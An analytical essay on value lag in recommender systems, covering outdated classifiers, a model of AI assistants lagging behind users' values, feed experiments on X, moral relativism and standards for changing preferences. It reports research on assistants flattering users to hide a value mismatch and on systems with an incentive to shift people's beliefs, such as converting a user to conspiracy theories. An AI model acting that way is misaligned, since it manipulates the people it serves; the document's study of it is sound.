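When people revise a norm, software built under the old one stays the same until somebody changes it. Value lag is the gap between the values encoded in a system and those the people it serves now hold, and it can grow even if the code doesn't change.

The parts of a recommender usually go out of date at different times. A company may retrain its click-prediction model every night but still give its human raters guidelines written three years ago.

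### How each part ages

A label records what one rater thought of a post on one day. Suppose a rater in 2015 marked a post as hateful because it contained a slur, and the people it targeted have since reclaimed the word and use it among friends. A classifier trained on such labels will now demote their conversations. Engineers who test it against other labels from 2015 will miss the problem, because those labels are out of date too. Labels can also become too lenient. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that concepts of harm have broadened over the past 50 years, so raters today may object to remarks that earlier raters let through.

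Classifiers can become outdated even if the norm stays the same, because language changes. "Gammon" is a kind of ham, but people in Britain began using the word as a political insult. A classifier will miss the insult if the word appears mainly in recipes in its training data. *Before the Outrage* (2025), a survey of research on predicting antisocial behaviour online, adds that people also change their wording to evade detection. Abusers therefore have a reason to invent a new term once a classifier reliably catches the old one.

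Engineers need new examples to keep up with new words, but when a norm changes, they need to judge their existing examples again.

A weight preserves the trade-off someone made when setting it, as Facebook's multiplier for live video did until the company capped it. A weight's effect can also change while the number stays the same. For example, a penalty on insults shrinks over time if the classifier gives new insults a lower probability than it gave old ones, just as a global penalty falls more lightly on threats in Amharic.

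Updating a classifier can also change the standard it applies. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes 2023 research on Perspective API, a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity. Its scores changed enough over time to alter how researchers ranked other models. An operator that demotes every comment scoring above 0.8 may therefore be applying a different standard than it did a year ago.

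A metric can stay in use after the reason for choosing it no longer holds. Time spent on a page was a sensible check on clickbait because people who felt cheated soon left. If an app later starts playing the next video automatically, time spent can increase without anyone deciding to stay. Managers may still judge new versions by this metric, partly to compare the results with earlier years.

### Tests on later data

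The claim that hate speech classifiers get worse over time rests largely on older work. *HALTT* (2026), which builds a historical lexicon of hateful terms, reports that performance falls sharply on data far from the training period, but the studies it cites are from 2020 and 2022.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 newer models on 3,000 Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2022. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hateful posts that a model catches with the share of posts it flags that are hateful. GPT-4o did best overall, but its score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for posts from 2017 to 0.60 for posts from 2022. Most of the other models also did worse at detecting hateful posts in the later data and better at recognising harmless ones. The researchers suggest that the models rely too much on older associations, such as gammon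 with ham.

GPT-4o's F1 score fell mostly because the mix of posts changed. Another model, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post in any year. If it labelled every post harmless, its score on harmless posts depends only on their share of the sample, and that score implies that hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample but only 29 per cent of the 2022 one. When hateful posts become rarer, a larger share of the posts a model flags will be harmless, so F1 falls even if the model is as good as before. GPT-4o's approximate error rates can be calculated from the published scores.

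| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts in the sample | 50% | 29% |
| F1 score on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Hateful posts that GPT-4o caught | 81% | 81% |
| Harmless posts that it wrongly flagged | 31% | 36% |

Even if GPT-4o's error rates had been the same on the 2022 posts as on the 2017 posts, it would have scored only about 0.63 for 2022. The models' training data also ran to 2021 or later, so most of the posts were written before it ended. The yearly scores are therefore weak evidence that classifiers miss more hate as they age.

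A second experiment in the same study better isolates the effect of new words. The researchers took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a newly coined word of the same meaning. The label should have stayed the same, but GPT-4o changed it in 9 per cent of cases, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10 per cent. Perspective API changed only 3 per cent. Some of these changes may not have occurred because the words were new, since replacing a word with any other can change the label of a borderline sentence.

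The clearest recent decline is in predictions of engagement. For *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), researchers trained a classifier once to predict engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, then tested it every week for a year. The probability that it would rank a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than chance. Unlike F1, this measure does not depend on how common the positive cases are. Retraining every quarter on all the data so far kept the results much steadier. By the end of the year, a recommender using the original classifier would have been applying its weights to nearly useless predictions, however well its designers had chosen the weights. Retraining restores the accuracy of the predictions but does not update the weights.

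Newer training data is not always better. *ParsHate* (2026) found that a Persian hate speech model trained on tweets from 2020 to 2023 did worse on tweets from earlier years. Training on all the years gave steadier results. This matters for a recommender because old posts can still be recommended, and some users still use words in older ways.

Operators can also miss the decline if they track only changes in language across all posts. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that this overall change can remain modest while a toxicity model misses more harmful content. If a few hundred people adopt a code word for abuse, their targets will notice, but the vocabulary of millions of users will barely change.

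### A model of the lag

Even an encoding that keeps updating can trail behind the people it serves. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this for personal AI assistants that learn their users' values. It represents values as positions in a space, and it has three moving parts:

- *E*, the values that would best suit the user's surroundings, drifts at speed *v*.
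- *V*, the user's own values, moves towards *E* at rate *w* as the user adapts.
- *M*, the assistant's model of those values, follows *V* at rate *r*. It also pulls *V* back with strength *a*, because the user keeps dealing with an assistant that treats her as the person she used to be.

In each step, then:

change in *V* = *w*(*E* − *V*) + *a*(*M* − *V*)

change in *M* = *r*(*V* − *M*)

If the surroundings drift at a constant speed *v*, the user and the encoded model eventually move at that speed too. *M* moves at speed *r*(*V* − *M*), so the gap between the user and the encoded model is *v*/*r*. Putting this into the first equation gives *v* = *w*(*E* − *V*) − *av*/*r*, so the user lags behind the surroundings by *v*(*a* + *r*)/(*rw*).

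The table uses the default drift (0.002 per step) and adaptation rate (0.05) from the researchers' simulations. Their default for both *a* and *r* is 0.1.

| Pull (*a*) | Learning rate (*r*) | Gap between user and model | User's lag behind surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

When the assistant has no pull on the user, the user trails the surroundings by 0.04, or 20 steps of drift. An assistant with pull increases this lag to 40 steps if it learns quickly and to 220 if it learns ten times more slowly. As the third row shows, slow learning does not harm the user unless the assistant also has pull.

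### Why users may not notice

The gap in the third column does not depend on *a*. At *r* = 0.1, the assistant is 0.02 away from users' own values whether or not it influences them. So users can't tell from how well the assistant fits them that it is holding them back.

In the model, the probability that a person uses the assistant is e^(−5 × gap²), so use falls as this gap widens. The probability is 99.8 per cent at a gap of 0.02 and 82 per cent at a gap of 0.2, so most use continues even where the user is 220 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". The trap gets worse if the assistant flatters people into overlooking the mismatch. If flattery hides 90 per cent of the penalty, use at a gap of 0.2 rises from 82 to 98 per cent.

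Something similar could happen with a feed. If a person's feed reflects what she liked two years ago, and she has changed less because of it, she will find it satisfactory. To suspect a problem, she would need to see other people's feeds or remember what she had once hoped for from her own. Satisfaction surveys and engagement figures can miss the problem too, because they measure how well the feed fits the user as she is now.

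### Value lock-in

Value lock-in occurs when encoded values hold back further change in people's values. Tomašev and colleagues simulated it with a sudden large shift in the surroundings. A population under a weak pull (0.1) recovered quickly, while one under a strong pull (0.5), which they describe as trapped, was still far behind when the simulation ended 120 steps later.

Their equations suggest that the assistant's pull slows users but does not stop them permanently. With the default rates, a single user still has about 6 per cent of the distance to cover after 120 steps if the pull is weak, and about 37 per cent if it is strong. In both cases the user keeps catching up, because the assistant follows the user and its pull fades as the two converge.

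The delay becomes more serious if the surroundings themselves depend on what people value, as laws and customs do. Let *k* be the rate at which institutions move towards the values that people currently hold. The surroundings then drift at only

*v* ÷ [1 + (*k*/*w*)(1 + *a*/*r*)]

If *k* is 0.05, this drift runs at half its original speed when there is no pull, a third with the fast-learning assistant and a twelfth with the slow one. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". It would be hard to see, because in the slowest case the user's lag shrinks from 0.44 to about 0.04 as the surroundings almost stop moving.

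Researchers disagree about whether faster learning is enough to prevent lock-in. In the model, an assistant that learned instantly would exert no drag. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that just following people's values still tends to reinforce the status quo. The answer depends partly on how people find out that conditions have changed. The assistant in the model does not affect *w*, the user's ability to learn from her surroundings, but a recommender chooses much of what she sees of those surroundings. If a narrow feed halved *w* to 0.025, her lag would double at any learning rate, and giving the recommender a perfect copy of her present values would not reduce it.

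### What the model assumes

The model concerns assistants that talk to people and act for them. Its results apply to recommenders only by analogy, because a recommender such as a music app does not argue with its listeners.

It also assumes that each environment has a best set of values and that moving towards that set is good for people. Under this assumption, any pull towards the past can be expected to do harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an environment can change for the worse, for instance when human rights protections erode, and that attachment to older values might then protect people.

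None of the rates was measured in real people. A step could be a day or a year, and nobody knows whether a real system's pull is 0.1 or close to zero. The formulas help identify which quantities matter and in which direction, but the figures in the table are not estimates for any actual product.

### Whether feeds change the people who use them

The pull in the model is a form of recommender-induced change, meaning a change in people's preferences or values that the recommender helped cause. Field experiments on X show that feeds can change attitudes, at least a little.

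Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 American users during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, *Science*, 2025). A browser extension sent each feed to a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days with no changes, some participants spent a week with these posts pushed far down their feeds, while others saw more of them. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

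The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports that the first group saw 91 per cent less of this material than its control group. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 before the experiment and the day after it. The difference was about two points in each direction.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment on X's own algorithm. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions. Users switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change.

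| Change to the feed | Outcome | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) |
| More hostile posts | The same | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Algorithm switched on | Prioritising issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) |
| The same | Considering criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) |
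| The same | Holding a positive view of Ukraine's president | −7.4 points (−13.0 to −1.8) |

Several of the intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on party loyalty or on hostility between parties. This need not contradict the *Science* study, which removed nearly all the hostile posts. Switching on X's algorithm changed many things at once, including showing users more posts from political activists and entertainers and far fewer from news organisations.

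These are changes in attitudes, and as far as anyone knows, most are short-term. Participants in the re-ranking experiment felt less angry and sad while scrolling if they saw fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The difference in warmth lasted at least a day. The researchers compare its size to about three years of change in American partisan feeling.

Neither experiment measured basic values such as those on Schwartz's list. A person may think worse of a foreign leader because she has read different claims about him, while caring about security and fairness as much as before. Her policy priorities are closer to her values, but she might also rank crime higher because she now believes there is more of it. To show lasting value change, researchers would have to measure values directly, restore people's old feeds and survey them again months later.

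The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from the accounts people followed. Participants who switched to X's algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. As a result, the share of posts by conservative accounts would have been nine percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds. People who switched the algorithm off kept the accounts they already followed. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why a large 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects when it replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. However, nobody in their experiment switched the algorithm on and then off. They inferred persistence by comparing people who had chosen different settings before the experiment, and who may have differed in other ways.

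Such changes also make value lag harder to measure. A recommender might show someone activists, she might follow them, and the next model might learn that she likes activists. The gap between her and the model then closes because she changed. An operator who watches only the gap would count the update as a success. Whether recommenders should adapt to such changes is a separate question.

### Whether any fixed encoding must fail

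If language, norms and people all keep changing, it may seem that no fixed encoding could succeed. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues for a version of this claim about AI systems in general:

1. Records of what people do cannot establish what ought to be done. The same choice might express a conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding.
2. Values such as liberty and safety have no common measure, so no set of weights between them is the correct one.
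3. A system changes the world it operates in, and with it the meaning of the concepts in its specification.
4. The usual remedy for each difficulty depends on something that another difficulty rules out. For example, collecting more data on behaviour does not help if the data reflect values that conflict.
5. A specification that has stopped updating is therefore not enough to keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations.

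Spizzirri places the trap at "closure", the point at which a specification stops responding to what it governs. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible view in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers that defines value alignment as an ongoing process.

The first two premises do little to show that closure is the problem, because they apply from the day a system launches, and just as much if engineers revise its specification every week. Engineers who change the weight on comments still have to trade conversation against quarrelling, and last week's clicks are no better than last year's at showing what a feed ought to contain. These premises give designers a reason to justify their choices by argument rather than by data alone, whether or not the specification stays open.

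The case against closure thus rests mainly on the third premise, and recommenders offer good evidence for it. Once Facebook gave comments a large weight, a "comment" became a free way to boost a post as well as a contribution to a conversation, which is why some comments consisted of a single full stop. A more careful original definition would not have captured this second meaning, because the rule itself created it.

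In the lag model, if closure keeps *M* from ever updating, its distance from *V* grows without limit as long as the surroundings keep drifting. With a pull of 0.1 and an adaptation rate of 0.05, the user moves only a third as fast as the surroundings, so she keeps falling further behind them too. With no pull, she stays 0.04 behind them, as before, and only the encoding goes out of date.

Not every fixed encoding must fail. Spizzirri accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for tools with a limited task and outside supervision. A recommender fits that description only partly, because its task is narrow but its choices can change what millions of people read and how they write. How soon an encoding fails also depends on how fast its subject changes. A recipe app's rule against recommending peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy can stay unchanged for decades, but its list of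 products that contain peanuts will need updating much sooner.

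## Which norms, and which changes, a recommender should follow

Updating a recommender to match its users' current values can make it worse if those values have changed for the worse or if the recommender itself changed them. Adapting it to local values carries a similar risk. Even if people in Cairo and Hanoi judge the same post differently, a feed should not necessarily treat it differently in the two cities.

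### From disagreement to deference

Concluding that recommenders should differ between societies because norms differ requires a further premise, that local norms deserve deference. This premise is easy to miss because people use the term "moral relativism" for three separate claims.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes between kinds of relativism. Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and more significant than any agreement. Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a society, so "polygamy is wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, but is never simply true. Normative relativism, as Wong (1998) defines it in *Moral relativism*, is the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with the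 practices of people who have adopted a different morality. Of the three, only normative relativism prescribes what a company should do.

Moral disagreement between societies doesn't by itself show that outsiders should defer to local norms. Societies once disagreed about slavery, and few people now think that outsiders therefore owed deference to slaveholders. A feed may also have reason to vary between places that share the same values. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, notes that societies may apply the same values differently because their conditions differ. Suppose rumours about kidnappers have led mobs to kill strangers in one country but have only annoyed people in another. An operator that values lives equally in both has a reason to demote such rumours more heavily in the first. Wong also gives the relativist's reply that differing conditions don't explain some disagreements,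 such as those over eating animals.

Metaethical relativism doesn't establish a duty to defer either, so deference needs a separate moral defence. "Companies should defer to local norms" is a moral judgement, so if moral truth is relative, it is true only relative to groups whose standards support it. A company from a society that prizes spreading its own values would have no reason to defer. Someone who believes in universal moral truths can favour deference because she believes self-government is valuable everywhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers reject the popular idea that relativism implies tolerance.

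### The case for following local norms

The best defence begins with the principle of self-government, that people who must live together under a rule have a claim to help make it. Ranking rules affect a country's elections, its news and how its citizens treat each other. Kenyans can vote out a government that handles public debate badly, but they can't vote out the foreign managers who set a feed's weights.

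Local people are also better able to tell whether a nickname is affectionate or threatening, and whether a post about a land dispute is likely to start an argument or a riot. An operator needs this knowledge to apply its values well, even if those values are correct.

Some norms are worth following largely because other people already follow them. France forbids campaigning on the eve of an election, which makes it harder to launch an accusation that the target has no time to answer. Other democracies have no such pause, and neither arrangement is obviously better. But once French parties and broadcasters observe the pause, a feed that promotes campaign posts that day gives an advantage to whoever breaks the rule.

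Distrust of foreign companies strengthens the case. A company that earns money from attention has a motive to conclude that universal values require whatever keeps people scrolling. Powerful outsiders also have a long history of mistaking their own customs for morality. In the colonial period, most Europeans thought their values superior to everyone else's, and early anthropologists shared that assumption. An operator that feels sure a foreign norm is backward should remember how often people in its position have been wrong.

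### The case against

These arguments assume that the people who live under a norm share it, but often only some of them do. A government may proclaim values that most citizens privately reject, and a company that follows those values defers to officials rather than to the public. Even values that most people sincerely hold do not represent those who disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* lists neglect of diversity within a culture among the objections to relativism. The ratings of offensive comments discussed earlier give this objection some support, since individual differences explained far more of the variation than country and region did.

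Some norms are also oppressive. If most people in a country think that women should not discuss politics in public, a recommender that demotes women's political posts helps to silence them. Self-government can't justify this, because women are among the people who are supposed to govern. The demotion also makes the norm harder to change. Fewer people hear from the women who object, so support for the norm may be just as high in next year's survey.

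This objection is weaker against the arguments from local knowledge and coordination, because they are reasons to serve people's interests in a way that suits the place. They give an operator no reason to sacrifice some residents' interests to other residents' opinions. Distrust of companies can be a reason for or against deference, since a company that defers to a government may be protecting its revenue.

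### A minimum of human rights

A common compromise is to protect basic human rights everywhere and let other norms vary. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) state that companies should respect internationally recognised rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government does. In a recommender, these rights would constrain the operator, who could not demote people because of their ethnicity, promote incitement to violence or expose someone's medical records. Within those limits, local norms could influence how much nudity, swearing or political argument a feed shows by default.

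People dispute the minimum too. In 1947, during the UN debate about universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. No country voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights the following year, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the Soviet Union.

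Disagreement about which norms belong in a minimum doesn't justify having no minimum and deferring to local majorities. People also dispute the principle that local majorities should prevail, so an operator that gave up every disputed principle would have to give up that one too. People can also agree on a list of norms without sharing a philosophy. Jacques Maritain, a French philosopher involved in UNESCO's work on human rights, reported that people with opposed beliefs could agree on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

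The objection has more force against the details of the minimum. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have joined, requires them to prohibit incitement to racial and religious hatred. The United States joined with a reservation to protect free speech. Americans and Germans can therefore agree that freedom of expression is a right but disagree about whether it covers a particular hateful post. An operator that writes either country's answer into its minimum and calls it universal has exported a local norm. This is a reason to keep the minimum short and limit it to acts, such as threats and persecution, that nobody could reasonably ask the victims to accept.

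Tomašev and colleagues give another reason for restraint. In one extension of their model of personal AI assistants, a developer's fixed set of values pulls all users towards it, and groups become less distinct even without strong social ties between them. An operator that ranked posts everywhere by how well they expressed one set of ideals might have a similar effect. A short list of prohibitions is less likely to have this effect, because it does not push people who already comply towards any particular way of life.

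### When most people want a minority demoted

Suppose 70 per cent of people in a country want platforms to demote posts by same-sex couples. An operator that deferred completely to local norms would demote the posts in everyone's feed. An operator with a human-rights minimum would refuse, because the posts break no rule that applies to other couples and demoting them would single out people for who they are.

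The operator could still let the 70 users in 100 who dislike the posts filter them out, while the other 30 keep seeing them. This leaves unmet only the wish that *other people* not see them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such wishes external preferences, and argued that counting them can deny some people equal concern. How many people see a couple's posts should not depend on how many strangers want the posts hidden from others.

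Filters have side effects that the operator would need to limit. As with the Quebec singer's song discussed earlier, skips by the 70 could reduce what the 30 see unless the operator discounts those skips. The controls can also do more than users intend. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people re-ranked their feeds with sliders for values. One participant turned up "achievement" to get more posts about AI and also got posts about a motivational speaker, which was a welcome surprise. But someone who turns up "tradition" to see folk music might unintentionally stop seeing gay couples. A filter that is acceptable for a social feed would also be unacceptable on a job site, where employers could use it to avoid seeing gay applicants.

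Local knowledge helps the minority here. Where exposure could lead to violence, a couple may want friends to see their photo but not strangers. The operator could ask the couple before recommending such posts beyond their followers. This local rule would reduce the posts' reach, but the couple would control it.

If the law orders the demotion, the operator has fewer options. It can contest the order, comply only within that country and tell the couple what it has done, or withdraw the service. Withdrawing keeps the operator from taking part in the demotion, but it may also take away the couple's best way of finding other people like them.

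### An emigrant and her home feed

Suppose a nurse moved from Manila to Oslo ten years ago and still reads Filipino news and her cousins' posts. Her home feed includes graphic photographs of crime scenes. Suppose also that most Norwegians would prefer not to see them. In the international survey of harms described earlier, people in the Philippines ranked violent content as less severe than people in any of the other seven countries did.

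Relativism does not settle whose standards apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes agent relativism, the view that the standards of a person's own group apply, from appraiser relativism, the view that the standards of whoever is judging apply. An agent relativist would judge a photographer in Manila by Filipino norms, while an appraiser relativist in Oslo would use Norwegian ones. If the nurse does the judging, she may hold a mixture of both.

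The reasons for deference are more helpful because they apply to different parts of the feed. Legal bans depend mostly on territory and insults on language, so the recommender should follow Norwegian law on bans and the judgement of Filipino speakers on insults. The nurse can decide for herself what is too gruesome to look at. Posts may also affect people in Manila. A video that would shame a teenager in the nurse's old neighbourhood could hurt the girl there, however relaxed people in Oslo are about it, so the recommender should apply the norms of the girl's community about exposure even when the viewer is abroad.

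The nurse's idea of the norms at home may also be out of date. If Filipinos have revised a norm since she left, her feed could follow either the version she grew up with or the current one. To choose, the operator needs a view about which changes a feed should follow.

### Progress, drift and changes the feed caused

Moral progress is a change for the better, such as the rejection of slavery. Drift is a change that no good reason supports, such as a shift in which swear words people find shocking. Recommender-induced change is defined by its cause, whether or not the change is good. A feed might cause moral progress by introducing people to neighbours they had feared, or harmful drift by making mockery seem normal.

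An operator should usually follow harmless drift in norms. Manners work because people share them, so a classifier that enforces the politeness of 1995 serves nobody. An operator also has reason to follow changes that are progress and resist those that are harmful, but can rarely tell from the data which is which. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the move from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks arbitrary in a record of preferences. The record contains what people chose but not their reasons.

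Edelman and colleagues propose representing values together with the reasons that support them. Software could then distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from those due to pressure or manipulation. For example, an operator might ask whether people changed their minds after hearing from those affected, or only after seeing a post several hundred times. They concede that such approaches are still mostly theoretical. The test also depends on who does the reflecting, because a person whom a feed has thoroughly persuaded may sincerely endorse the result.

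### Why updating can be circular

Suppose 40 per cent of an app's users approve of political mockery in their feeds, and the operator tries two versions for a year, one with more mockery and one with less. Approval rises to 60 per cent among users who get more and falls to 25 per cent among those who get less. If the operator then asks users what they want, most of the first group will say to keep the mockery and most of the second will say to keep it out. Both groups will answer honestly, but each will favour the version it was given because that version shaped its preferences.

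An operator that updates toward either result treats its own influence as independent evidence of what people want. Any feed that leads people to approve of it would pass this test, whatever it contained. Field experiments suggest that feeds shift some attitudes, at least slightly, so the problem is more than hypothetical.

To avoid this circularity, the operator needs a judgement that its feed did not produce. It could use people's views from before they saw the feed, or the views of similar people who never saw it. But the earlier views may be uninformed, and people who have never tried something may judge it poorly.

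Trying to avoid all influence would also be a mistake. Brown argues that recommendations can help people understand themselves, much as a mother's question might make her child reconsider becoming a doctor. A man who has always thought he had no interest in poetry may learn otherwise from a poem he did not ask for. Brown's condition is that users should be able to control the recommender and find out why it recommended something, because an unexplained recommendation can mislead them about who they are.

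Users can do a little to limit how far a recommender shifts their opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who deliberately click less for this purpose. In the model, when everyone else stays passive, a user who reduces her clicks step by step limits the shift better than one who keeps to a fixed rate. But she also consumes less of the content she came for, and she has to suspect the influence before she can respond to it.

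### Eight standards for a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine the circle formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend a standard model of decision-making so that a person's way of scoring outcomes can change, including in response to the system's actions.

Their example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. In his original state, he gives each showing a score of −100 and would want the system never to show them, even if he became a believer. Exposure turns him into a believer, who scores each showing at +100 and would want the system to continue even if he lost his belief. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. No policy is best by both his original standards and his standards as a believer.

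The table applies eight standards to a choice between showing Bob conspiracy theories three times and doing nothing. It assumes that he starts as a non-believer and that doing nothing scores zero.

| Standard | Whose scores count | Result for Bob | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so show them | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Bob's at the end | +300, so show them | Ignores his original objection |
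| Initial | Bob's at the start | −300, so don't | Can lock in whatever he believed first |
| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have had without the system | −300, so don't | Gives up on helping him improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each moment, but the system may not alter how he would have changed | Showing them is forbidden | May leave almost nothing the system can do |
| Myopic | Bob's now, for the next step only | −100, so don't | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
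| Privileged | Those of the self that designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every self Bob could become | −300 for one self, so don't | Often permits only inaction |

Six of the standards can protect Bob in this case, but some of the results change if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences. The initial standard then favours showing him conspiracy theories for ever, and would give the system a reason to restore his belief if he lost it. Retraining might not help, because as a believer he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

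Carroll and colleagues liken recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time to the real-time standard, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Under this standard it becomes worthwhile to convert Bob at the third showing. They also prove more generally that, in simple cases with two possible states and no way back, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change a person if she would yield more reward on average after the change than she ever could before it. Planning only one step ahead does not solve the problem, because such a system will choose clickbait, which gains a click now but loses the reader's trust later.

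Protecting people's original wishes can also leave them worse off. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy.

Bob's case seems easy because most readers think conspiracy theories are bad for him. But suppose a man from a bigoted family wants never to see posts by members of a minority, and would value them once he had seen some. His scores could be identical to Bob's, but many people would welcome the recommender's influence on him. An operator can't distinguish the two cases from the scores, so someone has to make a moral judgement about the content and about how the change came about.

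Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Recommender operators could reasonably match the standard to what is at stake. If a music app gradually gives someone a taste for jazz, the real-time standard seems good enough. If a feed might change someone's politics or view of their own body, the operator should require something closer to unambiguous desirability, even if that makes the feed duller.

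These standards also consider only one person's preferences, so they leave out other people whom a norm protects, such as a stranger whose humiliation Bob comes to enjoy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could represent a whole society's changing preferences, but those preferences can also change in ways that harm a minority.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

An operator could give weight to several of a user's selves instead of choosing one. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argued in 2019 that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of the values of her past, present and anticipated future selves. He called this the Aggregate Utility Solution. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that, in these terms, an assistant that learns only from a user's history gives all the weight to the user's past selves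 and none to her future ones.

Suppose Alice sets up a recipe app to help her eat healthily, then starts asking for fast food. The scores below show how much she values healthy and fast-food recommendations before and after this change, from 0 to 10.

| | Healthy recipes | Fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Alice when she set up the app | 10 | 0 |
| Alice now | 4 | 8 |
| Alice next year, if the app keeps to healthy recipes | 7 | 3 |
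| Alice next year, if the app switches to fast food | 3 | 10 |

In the first case, the app keeps to healthy recipes. With equal weights, healthy recipes score 7.0 and fast food 3.7. If present Alice gets 80 per cent of the weight and the others 10 per cent each, fast food scores 6.7 and healthy recipes 4.9. The result depends on the weights, which the scores don't determine. Adding the scores also assumes that a 10 means as much to one Alice as to another.

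The circularity also returns. If the app switched to fast food, the future Alice's scores would bring the equally weighted average to 6.0 for fast food and 5.7 for healthy recipes. Either policy therefore looks right once the app has adopted it. Pettigrew's approach is an improvement because it keeps an operator from ignoring a self altogether, but it can't determine which future self the operator should help bring about.

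People also find it hard to know what they will value later. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences change people in ways they cannot fully grasp beforehand. Someone who chooses her feed settings before having a child, for example, may not know what she will care about afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues take this as a warning against holding people to their present values. For a recommender, this is a reason to prefer settings that users can easily revise over predictions of who they will become.

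### Tracking, resisting and anticipating

An operator that only tracks changes in norms can hinder such change, because a feed that perfectly matched readers' norms would never show them anything that might lead them to revise those norms. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, accepts that people need authorities to simplify their moral decisions, but fears that those who never have to make moral judgements will lose the ability to question their own practices. She argues that systems which help people decide should regularly jolt them.

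Resisting change is easier to justify when the change threatens people's rights, but the remedy for lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues propose makes no exception for such cases. The assistant would loosen its hold and learn faster whenever the user's values were far from those that suited her surroundings. In practice, nobody can measure that distance directly. And if her surroundings had become more cruel, the remedy would help her become cruel too.

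A more ambitious idea is to anticipate progress. Qiu and colleagues trained language models on texts from nine centuries to stand in for people of each period, then tested whether alignment methods could predict later values as well as follow current ones. Extending the latest trend in a straight line never gave the best result, and either following current values or using a more complex extrapolation did better. The researchers call these results exploratory, and nearly all the texts were in English. Their measure of progress also gives higher scores for closeness to later centuries, so it counts any later change as an improvement.

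Forecasts of public opinion can be wrong. In the surveys of Americans described earlier, support for having technology companies restrict false information rose between 2018 and 2023. If it had kept rising at the same rate, it would have reached about 69 per cent in 2025, but it fell to 60. An operator that had tightened its rules expecting a further rise would have moved away from public opinion.

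Accurately predicting that a norm will change doesn't give an operator the authority to apply the new norm early. People are entitled to reach a new norm through their own arguments, and a recommender that promotes the predicted norm may cause the predicted change. The operator can more easily justify using the forecast to prepare, by not suppressing people who argue for the change, without ranking posts as if the new norm were already accepted.

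### What stability is worth

Frequent updating can do harm even when each update is right. A film-maker may spend six months on a documentary because a platform's feed favours long, carefully sourced videos. If the platform changes its ranking in the fifth month, she loses much of that work and learns not to plan so far ahead. Creators who have the resources to adapt to every change gain an advantage over those who don't. Readers also need some constancy, because they can't hold a company to a standard it keeps replacing.

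The legal theorist Lon Fuller made a similar point about law, arguing that a legal system can fail if its rules change too often for people to follow. People who depend on a platform for their income or audience plan around its ranking rules much as they plan around laws, although ranking rules don't command anyone to do anything.

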